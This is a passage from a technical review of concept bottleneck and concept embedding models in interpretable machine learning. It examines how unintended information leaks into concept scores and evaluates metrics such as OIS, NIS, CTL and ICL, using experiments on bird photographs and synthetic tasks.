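Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside a local patch. They also note that 43% is close to the 37.5% they reached using only the crowdworkers' annotations.

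The drop from 72% to 43% probably overstates the effect. A wing's shape may not fit into 33 pixels, so smaller patches also make the concepts harder to recognise, as the falling AUC shows. True species-level labels identify the species completely, so scores trained on them should contain some species information. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the network may alter more than the patch size.

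Joint training added species information even with small patches. In the 33-pixel model, it raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered the concept AUC from 0.83 to 0.72.

Each score in the 33-pixel model comes from one identifiable patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could also check location without saliency methods. They counted how often the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the right body part, in images 224 pixels wide. They compared training on species-level labels with training on the original labels for each photograph.

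| Body part | Species-level labels | Labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. Labels for each photograph reduced this bias, but the model still located tails and legs almost as badly. A stricter test checked whether the patch used for a concept was closer to the correct part than to another part with the same description, such as the same colour. It was closer 57% of the time with labels for each photograph and 52% with species-level labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

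To test CEMs, which don't tie scores to patches, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant body part instead. The concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, compared with about 0.017 when they blurred a random area. But the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and a user comparing the concept scores before and after would see almost no reason for the change.

This fits another of their results, in which a linear classifier given only the CEM's concept scores identified 69.7% of the species, compared with 76.9% for the CEM itself. With labels for each photograph, the gap was larger (52.2% against 67.5%). When the classifier received the embeddings instead, it came within two percentage points of the CEM's accuracy or slightly exceeded it, so the embeddings contained the information missing from the scores.

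The audit found that many concept scores depend on the wrong evidence, but it covered only CUB. It did not test corrections, so it does not show how much this harms a person who corrects the scores.

### Tying concepts to regions

Huang and colleagues suspected that the problem comes from average pooling, which blends the features of all image regions before the model scores the concepts. They replaced it with 2,000 prototypes, learned vectors that the model compares with each region separately. The model keeps only each prototype's best match and bases the concept scores on these matches.

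When training included extra terms to keep features aligned with the image, the box contained the right part 42–70% of the time, and species accuracy was one to three percentage points higher than for standard bottleneck models. The location results are not fully comparable, because Huang and colleagues used the new model's own prototype maps but a saliency method for the standard models.

In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave each concept one prototype and trained the model without human concept labels. They used CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, to find which concepts suit each image patch. A training term pushed each concept's score to depend on the patches that resemble that concept's prototype.

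When the relevant part of a bird was blacked out, the concept score kept 79% of its value, compared with 87% and 90% for two similar models without this training. Species accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 73.2% and 76.5% for the other two. The training therefore made the score depend more on the relevant part, with little loss of accuracy, but most of the score remained when that part was hidden. The model also inherits CLIP's biases and its weakness at recognising fine details.

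*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that makes the evidence for each concept visible. The model cuts an image into parts and compares each part with a set of prototype pictures. Each prototype has its own list of concepts, and a part receives the concepts of the prototype it most resembles. Because the model masks the rest of the image, a part's concepts can't depend on pixels outside it.

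A user can look through the prototypes and delete or relabel any that are wrong, which corrects the model for all future images. Colamonaco and colleagues tested this on a model trained on pictures of coloured digits with deliberately wrong labels. Relabelling the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%.

The model was slightly less accurate than a standard bottleneck model. On celebrity faces, its label accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.0% for the standard model, and its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3%. Adding prototypes improves accuracy but gives the user more pictures to check.

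On CUB, the model was about as accurate as a standard one (63.4% against 63.6%), but there Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole photograph as a single part. A user can check that a prototype bird with the concept "white tail" has a white tail, but can't tell whether a new photograph matched it because of the tail or the head.

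## How is unintended content measured, and which design choices increase it?

A bottleneck model can predict its concepts almost perfectly and still get most of its label accuracy from other information. Alshami and colleagues trained a standard model on PartImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled parts, using 40 concepts and 158 classes. Its concept accuracy was 99% and its label accuracy 71%, but a label predictor given the true concepts reached only about 12%. The other 59 percentage points must come from differences between concept scores that concept accuracy doesn't measure.

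Concept accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a score falls, so 0.71 and 0.93 both count as "present". AUC is somewhat more sensitive to differences in scores, but it equals 1 whenever every image with the concept scores above every image without it, however the scores vary within each group.

Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of models that were equally accurate but responded differently to corrections. They summarised the response in an intervention score:

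S = A_true − A_corrected

A_true is the accuracy of a label predictor trained from scratch on the true concepts. A_corrected is the accuracy of the model's own label predictor after an oracle replaces every concept score with its true value. Both predictors then receive the same input, so a gap means the model's own predictor was fitted to inputs that differ from the true concepts.

| Task | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
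|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| Table of numbers | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| Flat shapes | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| Flat shapes | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3D scenes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3D scenes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

The tabular task is a version of the three-concept majority task that Mahinpei and colleagues designed. The other two tasks use computer-generated pictures, with five concepts for the flat shapes and six for the 3D scenes. The two models in the last pair were about equally accurate before an oracle corrected all six concepts. Afterward, one still got every label right, while the other got only about a third right.

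### Measures from disentanglement research

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* that existing measures of disentanglement don't suit concept models. Most penalize any dependence between factors, but true concepts are often correlated, as black crowns and black throats are in birds, so an encoder that represented both correctly would score worse. Many also assume a single number per concept, so they can't evaluate concepts represented as vectors.

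The same researchers showed that the measures can also miss extra content. They generated 3,000 combinations of five mildly correlated concepts and wrote two sets of scores for them by hand. In the pure set, each score was random, between 0.95 and 1 for a present concept and between 0 and 0.05 for an absent one. For the impure set, they cut each range into 16 slots, one for every combination of the other four concepts, and drew the score from the matching slot. Anyone who knew the slots could work out all five concepts from a single score.

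| Measure | Better when | Pure scores | Impure scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity score | Lower | 4.69% | 22.58% |
| Niche impurity score | Lower | 66.25% | 72.36% |
| Mutual information gap | Higher | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| SAP | Higher | 48.74% | 48.83% |
| R⁴ | Higher | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| DCI disentanglement | Higher | 99.99% | 99.50% |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the measures in the first two rows, and the other four come from disentanglement research. Of those four, only DCI showed a statistically significant change, of half a percentage point.

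This result somewhat understates how well the mutual information gap can work. For each concept, the gap is the difference in information between the two scores that contain the most information about it. In the impure set, every score contains complete information about every concept, so the gap should have been zero. It stayed near 100% because the researchers estimated the information with a histogram of 20 bins. Over a range from 0 to 1, each bin is 0.05 wide, so all 16 slots fall into a single bin. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also suspect the estimate rather than the metric itself, and prefer to measure information by training a small network to extract it.

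In their 2026 benchmark, Alshami and colleagues still define purity as the gap between each true concept's best and second-best matches among all the predicted concepts. If two true concepts nearly always occur together, this gap will be small even for a perfect encoder. The researchers attribute the low purity of hard models on two datasets of object parts to the datasets themselves, so the score is better suited to comparing models on one dataset than to comparing datasets.

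### The oracle impurity score

Mahinpei and colleagues tested how well each node predicted concepts other than its own. Their concepts were independent, so an AUC of 0.5 meant the node was pure. The oracle impurity score (OIS) extends this test to correlated concepts by replacing 0.5 with the AUC obtained by predicting from the concept's true label.

For every pair of concepts i and j, a small neural network learns to predict the true value of concept j from the representation of concept i. Its AUC on fresh data is the entry πᵢⱼ(ĉ) of a k by k matrix. A second matrix, with entries πᵢⱼ(c), comes from doing the same with the true value of concept i in place of its representation. The score measures the distance between the two matrices:

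OIS = (2/k) √( Σᵢⱼ (πᵢⱼ(ĉ) − πᵢⱼ(c))² )

The score is twice the root mean square difference between the AUCs and their matching reference values. Each difference is at most 0.5, so the score ranges from 0 to 1.

Mahinpei and colleagues, for example, trained a joint model on a complete set of three concepts. Each node predicted its own concept with an AUC of almost exactly 1 and the other two with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, whereas the true labels would give 1 and 0.5. The three differences on the diagonal are therefore almost zero, the other six average 0.15, and the OIS is about 0.25.

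The OIS squares differences, so it ignores their direction. It rises as much when a representation predicts other concepts worse than the true label does, or predicts its own concept badly, as when the representation contains too much information. Squaring also keeps chance differences from cancelling out, which is probably why even the hand-written pure scores got an OIS of 4.7% instead of zero.

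The OIS of 22.6% for the impure scores is, if anything, too low. At the correlation used in the test, the true value of one concept predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58, while a network that decoded the slots perfectly would reach an AUC of 1. These values give an OIS of about 75%, so the small networks found less than a third of the extra information. The slots were only 0.003 wide, and a small network trained for 25 passes through the data tends to smooth over such fine differences. A label predictor is usually a small network too, and might also have missed them. The OIS is best understood as a measure of the extra information that a small network can use.

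It also takes a lot of computation. For the 112 bird concepts, it requires training more than 12,000 small networks, and the result varies between runs because the training is random.

### The niche impurity score

Information about a concept can also be spread over many scores, none of which reveals much alone. The niche impurity score (NIS) measures this by removing every score whose correlation with a concept is above some threshold, then testing how well a small network can predict the concept from the remaining scores. The NIS is the average AUC of these predictions over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value near 0.5 means that the network predicts little better than chance, and a value near 1 means that it predicts almost perfectly.

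Unlike the OIS, the NIS doesn't subtract what the true labels would achieve. The pure scores in the test got 66% largely because their five concepts were correlated, so four of them helped predict the fifth. Parisini and colleagues found high values for hard models on every dataset they tried, and in the matched pairs above the NIS tended to be lower for the model with more leakage. They conclude that the NIS is unsuitable for measuring leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* still uses the OIS and NIS to show that its training penalty reduces leakage, including when many concepts are missing.

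### Leakage about the label and about other concepts

Both impurity scores concern information about other concepts. Neither directly measures information about the label, which is what a jointly trained encoder has most reason to add. Parisini and colleagues therefore defined a score for each kind of leakage. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

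This is the share of the label's entropy that the predicted concept accounts for, minus the share that the true concept accounts for. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) of concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

ICL compares how much the predicted values of two concepts reveal about each other with how much their true values do. A negative difference in either formula is set to zero, because it means that the model has learned the concept poorly. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts, and its ICL is the average over pairs of concepts.

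A small case shows how the scores behave. Let c₁ and c₂ be independent fair coins, and let the label y be 1 if at least one of them is 1. Then y is 1 in three of the four combinations, and its entropy is

H(y) = −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ = 0.811 bits

If c₁ is 1, the label is certain. If c₁ is 0, the label equals c₂, which is a coin flip with 1 bit of entropy. On average, half a bit of uncertainty about the label remains once c₁ is known, so I(c₁; y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, or 38% of H(y). The table gives the CTL for three things that the first concept's score might encode.

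| What ĉ₁ encodes | I(ĉ₁; y) | CTL₁ |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ only | 0.311 bits | 0 |
| c₁ and the label | 0.811 bits | 0.62 |
| c₂ instead of c₁ | 0.311 bits | 0 |

The middle row is the worst case. A score that fully encodes y accounts for all of H(y), and 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

In the last row, ĉ₁ encodes c₂ instead of c₁. The CTL doesn't detect this error because c₂ is exactly as informative about the label as c₁. The ICL detects it if ĉ₂ also encodes c₂, because ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are then identical although the true concepts are independent, which gives an ICL of 1. If the encoder had swapped the two concepts, both leakage scores would be zero, and only concept accuracy would reveal the error. The leakage scores therefore supplement concept accuracy but can't replace it.

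The two kinds of leakage also overlap. Suppose each score encodes its own concept and the label. When c₁ is 0, the label determines c₂, so ĉ₁ also contains information about c₂. The ICL is 0.67 even though the encoder added only the label.

The ICL has a weakness of its own when predicted concepts vary continuously. The entropy of a continuous score depends on how finely one measures it, so the ICL, which divides by that entropy, depends partly on the method of estimation. (Vectors add a further difficulty, which the next section takes up.)

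Other researchers have adopted the scores, though not always in the same form. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides both terms of the ICL by the entropies of the predicted concepts, while the original formula divides the second term by the entropies of the true concepts. ICL values from different papers therefore may not be comparable.

*Measuring What Matters* shows a larger gap in CTL and ICL. Both are computed only from the concept representations, so they miss any side channel that bypasses those representations. The paper reports a CTL of 0.052 and an ICL of 0.012 for a standard bottleneck model, and 0.002 and 0.000 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scores lower because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

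### How well the scores predict the effect of corrections

To validate their leakage scores, Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit models with many values of λ and checked whether models with higher leakage also had higher intervention scores. A higher intervention score means a greater loss of accuracy after correction. They used the three synthetic tasks, each in one version with weak or no correlation between concepts and another with strong correlation. They also used two image datasets, CUB (birds) and HAM10K (skin lesions labelled benign or malignant). The table gives the Pearson correlations between the leakage scores and the intervention score.

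| Setting | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Table of numbers, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, uncorrelated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, strongly correlated | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D scenes, uncorrelated | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D scenes, strongly correlated | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
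| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The CTL had a stronger correlation than the OIS in all eight settings, and its correlation was always statistically significant. The paper also claims that the ICL outperforms the OIS, but in its results the ICL had a stronger correlation in only five settings and a slightly weaker one in the other three.

A correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the intervention score, and one of 0.84 for about 70%. Some correlation is expected because the models differed in λ. A low λ weakens the link between scores and concepts, which increases leakage and makes corrections less useful, so any quantity that tracks λ would correlate somewhat with the intervention score. The three matched pairs are better evidence. In each pair, the CTL and ICL together identified the model with more leakage, while the OIS varied too much between repeated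 measurements to distinguish the two models.

The intervention score is also an imperfect measure of leakage. Errors after a correction can come from badly chosen stand-in values for logits, or from a label predictor that has adapted to its encoder's consistent errors, even when there is no extra information about other concepts or the label. Parisini and colleagues hold that good results after corrections don't rule out leakage, but their claim that poor results always indicate it is too strong.

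Park makes a related comparison, between the model's accuracy with its own concept predictions and its accuracy when given all the true concept values. A drop with the true values means the model had relied on something outside the concept values. A rise is less informative, because correcting wrong concepts may raise accuracy more than removing the leaked information lowers it.

### Do hard models leak nothing in fact or by definition?

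Parisini and colleagues used hard models as a test that any leakage measure should pass. The CTL and ICL of these models did not differ significantly from zero on any dataset. Their OIS was above zero on every dataset, and about as high as that of the severely leaking models in the matched pairs. On this evidence, a reader can't tell from an OIS value alone whether a model leaks.

The test assumes that the correct answer is zero, which the paper says is true by definition. A hard model's label predictor was trained on the true concepts, so A_true and A_corrected measure the same thing, and the model's intervention score is also zero by construction.

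However, a hard model's mistakes can still contain information about the label, even if an independently trained label predictor can't learn to use it. This leakage can be substantial while the CTL stays close to zero. In a hypothetical example, 112 concepts and a label are all independent coin flips. The encoder is right about each concept 95% of the time, and whenever it is wrong, its answer matches the label. Each predicted concept then agrees with the label 55% of the time instead of 50%, which makes its CTL 0.007, a value that would be hard to distinguish from zero in any experiment. Yet a majority vote over the 112 predictions would give the right label about 86% of the time, while the true concepts would allow only 50%.

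Real encoders don't make such convenient errors, but the calculation shows what an average over single concepts can miss. The near-zero CTL that Alshami and colleagues also report for hard models is good evidence that no single concept leaks much, but weaker evidence that all the concepts together leak little.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes converting concept scores to zeros and ones as an ad hoc information bottleneck, which seems about right. The conversion limits each concept to 1 bit but doesn't control what that bit represents, and 112 concepts can together carry up to 112 bits, far more than the 7.64 needed to identify a bird species. For a joint model trained on species-level concept labels, Saralajew and colleagues found that a linear classifier identified 69.0% of species from the continuous scores and 68.5% after conversion to zeros and ones.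 Little of this counts as leakage in the strict sense, since the true concept labels also identify the species. However, a small difference in accuracy between continuous and converted scores doesn't show that the scores are free of information about the task label.

### Measuring all the concepts at once

Makonnen and colleagues proposed a measure that does consider the concepts together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

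Here c and ĉ stand for the whole lists of true and predicted concepts. The measure is how much the predicted concepts reduce uncertainty about the label when all the true concepts are already known. The estimate uses two classifiers, one trained to predict the label from the true concepts and the other from both the true and predicted concepts. It equals the first classifier's average log loss minus the second's. In the example with 112 coin flips, the estimate would come close to the full 1 bit, because a single mismatch between a true and a predicted concept reveals the label.

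However, the measure by Makonnen and colleagues can't detect anything when the concept set is complete. The true concepts then determine the label, so H(y | c) is zero and the predicted concepts can't add any information about it. In the case where y is 1 if either concept is present, the measure would be zero even if both scores encoded the label perfectly, whereas the CTL would be 0.62. The measure would also be zero on CUB with species-level labels. The CTL is better for checking whether a score called "black wing" is only about black wings, while the measure by Makonnen and colleagues is better for checking whether a model's labels can be explained by its concepts as a whole.

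Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage. Each data point had 500 or 2,500 features. Some of the features determined 50 or 200 true concepts, and the rest leaked into both the predicted concepts and the label. As more features determined the concepts, fewer were left to leak, and the estimates fell as they should in nearly every configuration. The estimates depended heavily on the choice of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, followed the expected trend most reliably, while random forests often gave negative estimates, even though the true amount of information cannot be negative. The negative estimates occurred on the smallest datasets. Makonnen and colleagues also tried the measure on jointly trained soft models and found that leakage fell as λ rose, but these models were also trained on synthetic data.

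### Too little weight on the concepts

Parisini and colleagues used the CTL and ICL to study four causes of leakage, changing one design choice at a time. They counted one kind of model as leaking more than another if both scores were higher, or if one was higher and the other about the same. They also chose encoders powerful enough to learn the concepts well, because weak encoders cause other problems. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had found that shrinking the encoder lowered concept accuracy and raised the OIS, and that shrinking the label predictor had smaller effects in the same directions.

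The most direct cause of leakage is a low concept weight λ. In soft and logit models, leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off at a minimum above zero that depended on the dataset and model type. Raising λ further could make things worse. In the table-of-numbers task with λ at 10 or more, only three of five training runs reached a label accuracy above 90%, and in the 3D scenes, leakage in soft models rose again to well above its minimum. λ therefore has a useful range, which Parisini and colleagues suggest finding by computing the leakage scores for several values.

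A high λ can't help if the training data contain a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave 75% of the training pictures in the flat-shapes task a background shade that matched their class. The model still recognised the concepts on clean pictures but predicted the labels badly, even though the concepts fully determine the label in this task. Its OIS and NIS were both higher than those of a model trained on clean pictures, probably because its concept scores also encoded the background.

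### Concept scores with too much room

A yes-or-no concept needs 1 bit, so any further capacity in its representation can hold other content. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, the lowest leakage logit models reached was higher than that of soft models on every dataset, and raising λ reduced leakage less in logit models. At low λ, both types leaked heavily and the difference largely vanished.

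Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw this affect corrections. They trained a soft and a logit model on the flat shapes, with similar concept and label accuracy. Random corrections raised the soft model's label accuracy and markedly lowered that of the logit model, which also had the higher OIS and NIS. The stand-in values for logits could have caused the drop, so they also compared two logit models that differed only in the size of the label predictor. Corrections helped the model with the larger predictor and harmed the one with the smaller predictor, which was again more impure.

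Saralajew and colleagues propose a way that concept logits might carry information about the species. A concept's logit is the product of the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. Only the angle reflects how well the image matches the concept. All concepts share the same feature vector, so a long one makes many logits extreme at once. In a standard model trained on birds, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the logits. Fixing both lengths at 1 reduced concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

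The drop to 3.4% is weak evidence for their conclusion that the lengths carry information about the species, though the conclusion may be correct. Their later models also fixed both lengths and gave each concept its own feature vector, yet a linear classifier still identified 72% of the species from the scores. The drop may be due more to the difficulty of training a label predictor on scores between −1 and 1.

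### Missing concepts

An incomplete concept set makes leakage more likely. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the biopsy concepts describes this. A model trained to match past treatments may therefore encode information about spread in a concept such as tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade would also change the information about spread that the model uses.

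Removing concepts from the datasets increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The comparisons used soft models trained on each of the five datasets with a low, a medium and a high λ. After the removal, 22 of the 112 concepts remained for the birds and 10 of 18 for the skin lesions. A label predictor given the true values of the remaining concepts reached between 66% and 84% accuracy, compared with practically 100% for the full sets.

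The models with a low λ kept almost all their label accuracy despite the missing concepts, which means leakage made up for them. A high λ lowered label accuracy but generally did not remove the extra leakage. If no more concept labels are available, Parisini and colleagues advise against using a concept-based model for the task. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* takes a more favourable view of leakage, which a later section evaluates.

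### A label predictor that is too simple

A complete set of concepts is of limited use if the label predictor can't combine them correctly. Many designers choose a single linear layer because its weights are easy to read. If the label depends on the concepts nonlinearly, joint training can compensate by moving part of the calculation into the encoder, which then outputs concept scores already adjusted towards the label.

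Parisini and colleagues tested this with soft models and linear label predictors on the three synthetic tasks, again at three levels of λ. They compared the original labels, which a linear layer can predict almost perfectly from the true concepts, with new labels that included products of concepts. Leakage was higher with the new labels in seven of nine cases, and a high λ generally did not prevent it.

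This result is less secure than the one for missing concepts. In the table-of-numbers task, the paper gives the new rule as

y = 1 if c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ ≥ 2

This rule requires the third concept and at least one of the other two. A linear layer can compute it exactly by checking whether c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ is at least 3. But the paper reports only 68.7% accuracy for a linear predictor trained on the true concepts, so either the printed rule contains an error or something else limited the predictor. Three of the nine cases come from this task.

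An overly simple predictor does not always lead to leakage. In the XOR task from the 2022 paper on concept embedding models, a jointly trained soft model with a linear label predictor could have succeeded by leaking the answer into its concept scores, but its accuracy stayed at 51%.

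## Do concept embeddings stay free of unintended content?

Concept embeddings carry information beyond their concepts. The designers of concept embedding models (CEMs) and their critics agree on this, and disagree mainly about whether it is a fault. The 2022 paper that introduced CEMs presented three findings as strengths, but each can also count as evidence of leakage.

### Three findings from 2022

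Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CEM and a hybrid model on the bird photographs with only 28 of the 112 concepts. They then trained a linear classifier for each of the other 84 concepts on the finished model's whole bottleneck. These classifiers were right 94.3% of the time with the CEM and 91.8% with the hybrid. The researchers concluded that the CEM's bottleneck is more interpretable and a better source of features for other tasks. But the result also means that the CEM's vectors for the 28 concepts contain information about the other 84, which a simple classifier can extract.

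Neither interpretation is firmly established. The classifiers used all 28 vectors together (448 numbers), so their accuracy doesn't show what any single vector contains. The paper doesn't report how well the true values of the 28 concepts would predict the other 84. They might predict them quite well, because the labels are set at the species level, so a bird's species determines all its concept values. When Parisini and colleagues later gave a label predictor the true values of 22 concepts, it identified the species 84% of the time. Some of the 94.3% may therefore come from ordinary correlations between the features of birds.

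Plots of single concepts are more direct evidence. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the embeddings for "has white wings" in two dimensions, using a method that keeps similar vectors close together. The photographs split clearly into two groups, with and without the concept, and each group contained smaller clusters. A photograph's nearest neighbours tended to show the same kind of bird. The researchers describe this as a hierarchy, sorted first by concept and then by task label, and take it as a sign that embeddings capture meaning beyond their concept labels. The pattern also fits the definition of concepts-task leakage, because a vector that separates white-winged birds by species contains information about the task label that "white wings" does not.

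Other researchers have put this extra content to use. Hill and colleagues looked for finer concepts inside a CEM by dividing each concept's vectors according to whether the model predicted the concept to be present or absent. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, on each group. *Digging Deeper* uses a version with two levels, which can find "apple" as a finer concept and "red apple" within it. These methods depend on the vectors containing more than their labels. Still, a finer version of the named concept is less misleading than information about the species, since a user who reads "contains vegetables" would hardly be misled if the vector also distinguished onions from carrots.

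Third, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the effect of user mistakes by deliberately setting randomly chosen concepts to the wrong value. The CEM lost little accuracy after a few such errors, while hard and soft models lost accuracy quickly. They suggest that the vector for the wrong state still carries information about the label, and conclude that users can trust a CEM to handle occasional mistakes.

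If their explanation is right, the same property makes a CEM less useful for "what if" questions. A radiologist might set a bone spur to "absent" to see how much the grade depends on it. The replacement vector comes from the same x-ray and may still indicate a severe case, so the grade may hardly change even if the spur matters a great deal. The hybrid model tolerated wrong values best because it barely responds to corrections of any kind, so tolerance is not a merit in itself.

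### Why the vectors have room for more

The concept labels supervise only p̂, while the label predictor receives the vectors. With 16 numbers per vector, p̂ depends on a single weighted sum of the 32 numbers in a concept's two vectors, so those numbers can vary in 31 independent directions without changing p̂.

In the extreme case, if the scoring function gave weight only to the first number in each vector, the other 15 could encode the species, the background or anything else without affecting the concept loss. Minimizing the label loss favors encoding whatever helps predict the label.

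Every number in the two vectors enters the scoring function, but the concept loss constrains only their weighted sum. The 2022 paper instead states that a CEM supervises the whole embedding and that all information from the image therefore has to flow through concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also estimated how much information about the image the bottleneck held during training. The amount kept rising in CEMs and hybrid models, while hard and soft models tended to lose information. The estimates depend on the number of units in the bottleneck, so comparing their levels between wide and narrow models isn't safe. The trends within each model are more reliable, and they fit the structural argument. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present the rise as a success because it explains how a CEM can predict both concepts and labels accurately, but it is a failure for someone who wants the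 bottleneck to contain only the concepts.

### Accurate labels from few concepts

Parisini and colleagues trained CEMs on their five datasets with different λ values and RandInt probabilities (RandInt replaces some predicted concepts with their true values during training). They estimated the share of the label's entropy that each concept's vector accounts for, then averaged the shares over the concepts. Models with a higher average predicted the label more accurately. Concept accuracy had no such relationship with label accuracy.

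The first result is almost inevitable, because the label predictor's only input is the vectors. The second is more informative, because if a CEM's labels depended mainly on its concepts, better concept predictions should usually have come with better labels.

Parisini and colleagues also cite a test from the 2022 paper, in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts barely changed the CEM's label accuracy. The accuracy was about 77% both with a quarter of the concepts and with all of them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had counted this as an advantage, because a CEM needs far fewer concept labels.

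The true values of 22 bird concepts are enough to identify species with 84% accuracy, but predicted values give much lower accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports that an independently trained soft model with 22 concepts reached only 47.6%. A CEM that stays near 77% with so few concepts therefore almost certainly gets much of its information about the species from elsewhere in the image.

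The 2026 audit by Saralajew and colleagues shows where this information is. The table compares the audit's results for models trained on the crowdworkers' labels. In every row but the last, a linear classifier predicts the species.

| Source of the species prediction | Standard model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Concept scores converted to 0 or 1 | 52.1% | 38.8% |
| Continuous concept scores | 57.2% | 52.2% |
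| Concept embeddings | – | 68.6% |
| The model's own label predictor | 58.2% | 67.5% |

The crowdworkers' labels gave 37.5% accuracy, and the CEM's yes-or-no predictions gave about the same. Its continuous scores added 13 percentage points, and its embeddings added another 16.

The standard model's yes-or-no predictions contained much more information about the species than the CEM's, although the two models predicted the concepts about equally well. This is probably because a standard model has to pass everything through its scores, while a CEM can use the rest of its vectors. The scores that a user sees may therefore contain less unintended content in a CEM than in a standard joint model, even though the CEM's label predictor receives more of it. With species-level labels, the steps between the CEM's figures were smaller (69.5%, 69.7% and 75.0%), as expected when the concept labels already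 identify the species.

### Information about other concepts

In models with one score per concept, a higher concept weight λ generally reduces interconcept leakage. In CEMs, however, Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ and the RandInt probability made each concept's vector more informative about its own concept but also about the others. They found no setting that both improved concept learning and reduced the information about other concepts.

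The probabilities p̂ behaved like the scores of a standard model, and their CTL and ICL (which measure leakage about the label and about other concepts) fell as λ rose. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the leaked information moves from the probabilities into the vectors. Their measurements are consistent with this, but they show two opposite trends, which can't establish that the same information moved.

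The rise in the vectors is also harder to interpret because Parisini and colleagues could not subtract the information that the true concept labels would provide, as CTL and ICL do. Estimates of mutual information are biased by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions. A true concept is one number and an embedding has 16, so the difference between their estimates would mix leakage with bias. Parisini and colleagues therefore compared CEMs only with one another.

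Without this baseline, a vector could appear to leak more information about other concepts when it is only representing its own concept more accurately. Suppose two concepts are each present in half the images, and are either both present or both absent in 80% of all images. The true value of one then provides 0.28 bits about the other. A representation that identifies its own concept correctly 75% of the time, with errors at random, provides 0.07 bits about the other. Making that representation perfectly accurate would quadruple the measured information about the other concept without any leakage.

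The case for interconcept leakage is strongest on datasets with uncorrelated concepts, because correlation between concepts can't explain the results there. Plots of the vectors also support it. When Parisini and colleagues coloured the first concept's vectors by the values of the second and third concepts, distinct groups appeared. In their table-of-numbers task, some of these groups separated data points with the same label, so label information alone can't explain them.

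### Distances between concepts

If vectors contain so much information about other concepts, one might expect related concepts to have similar vectors. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) tested this in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*. They averaged each concept's embedding over all the training images that contain the concept, then compared the distances between the averaged vectors with known relations between the concepts.

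In their simplest test, each handwritten digit always had its own colour. The concepts for a digit and its colour were therefore present in exactly the same images, and each should have been the other's nearest neighbour. This was true of 87% of concepts in CEMs, with a wide spread of 19 percentage points, and of 100% with three other methods, one of which uses only records of which concepts occur together. On the bird photographs, a concept's nearest neighbours in a CEM often changed between training runs, or after the researchers added a little noise to the data.

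Raman and colleagues then used the distances to fill in the concepts a person had not corrected, basing each one on the most similar concepts the person had corrected. Measuring similarity with CEM embeddings reduced accuracy on birds by up to 10%. Measuring it instead by how often concepts occur together in the training labels increased accuracy, provided the person had corrected between 20% and 80% of the concept groups.

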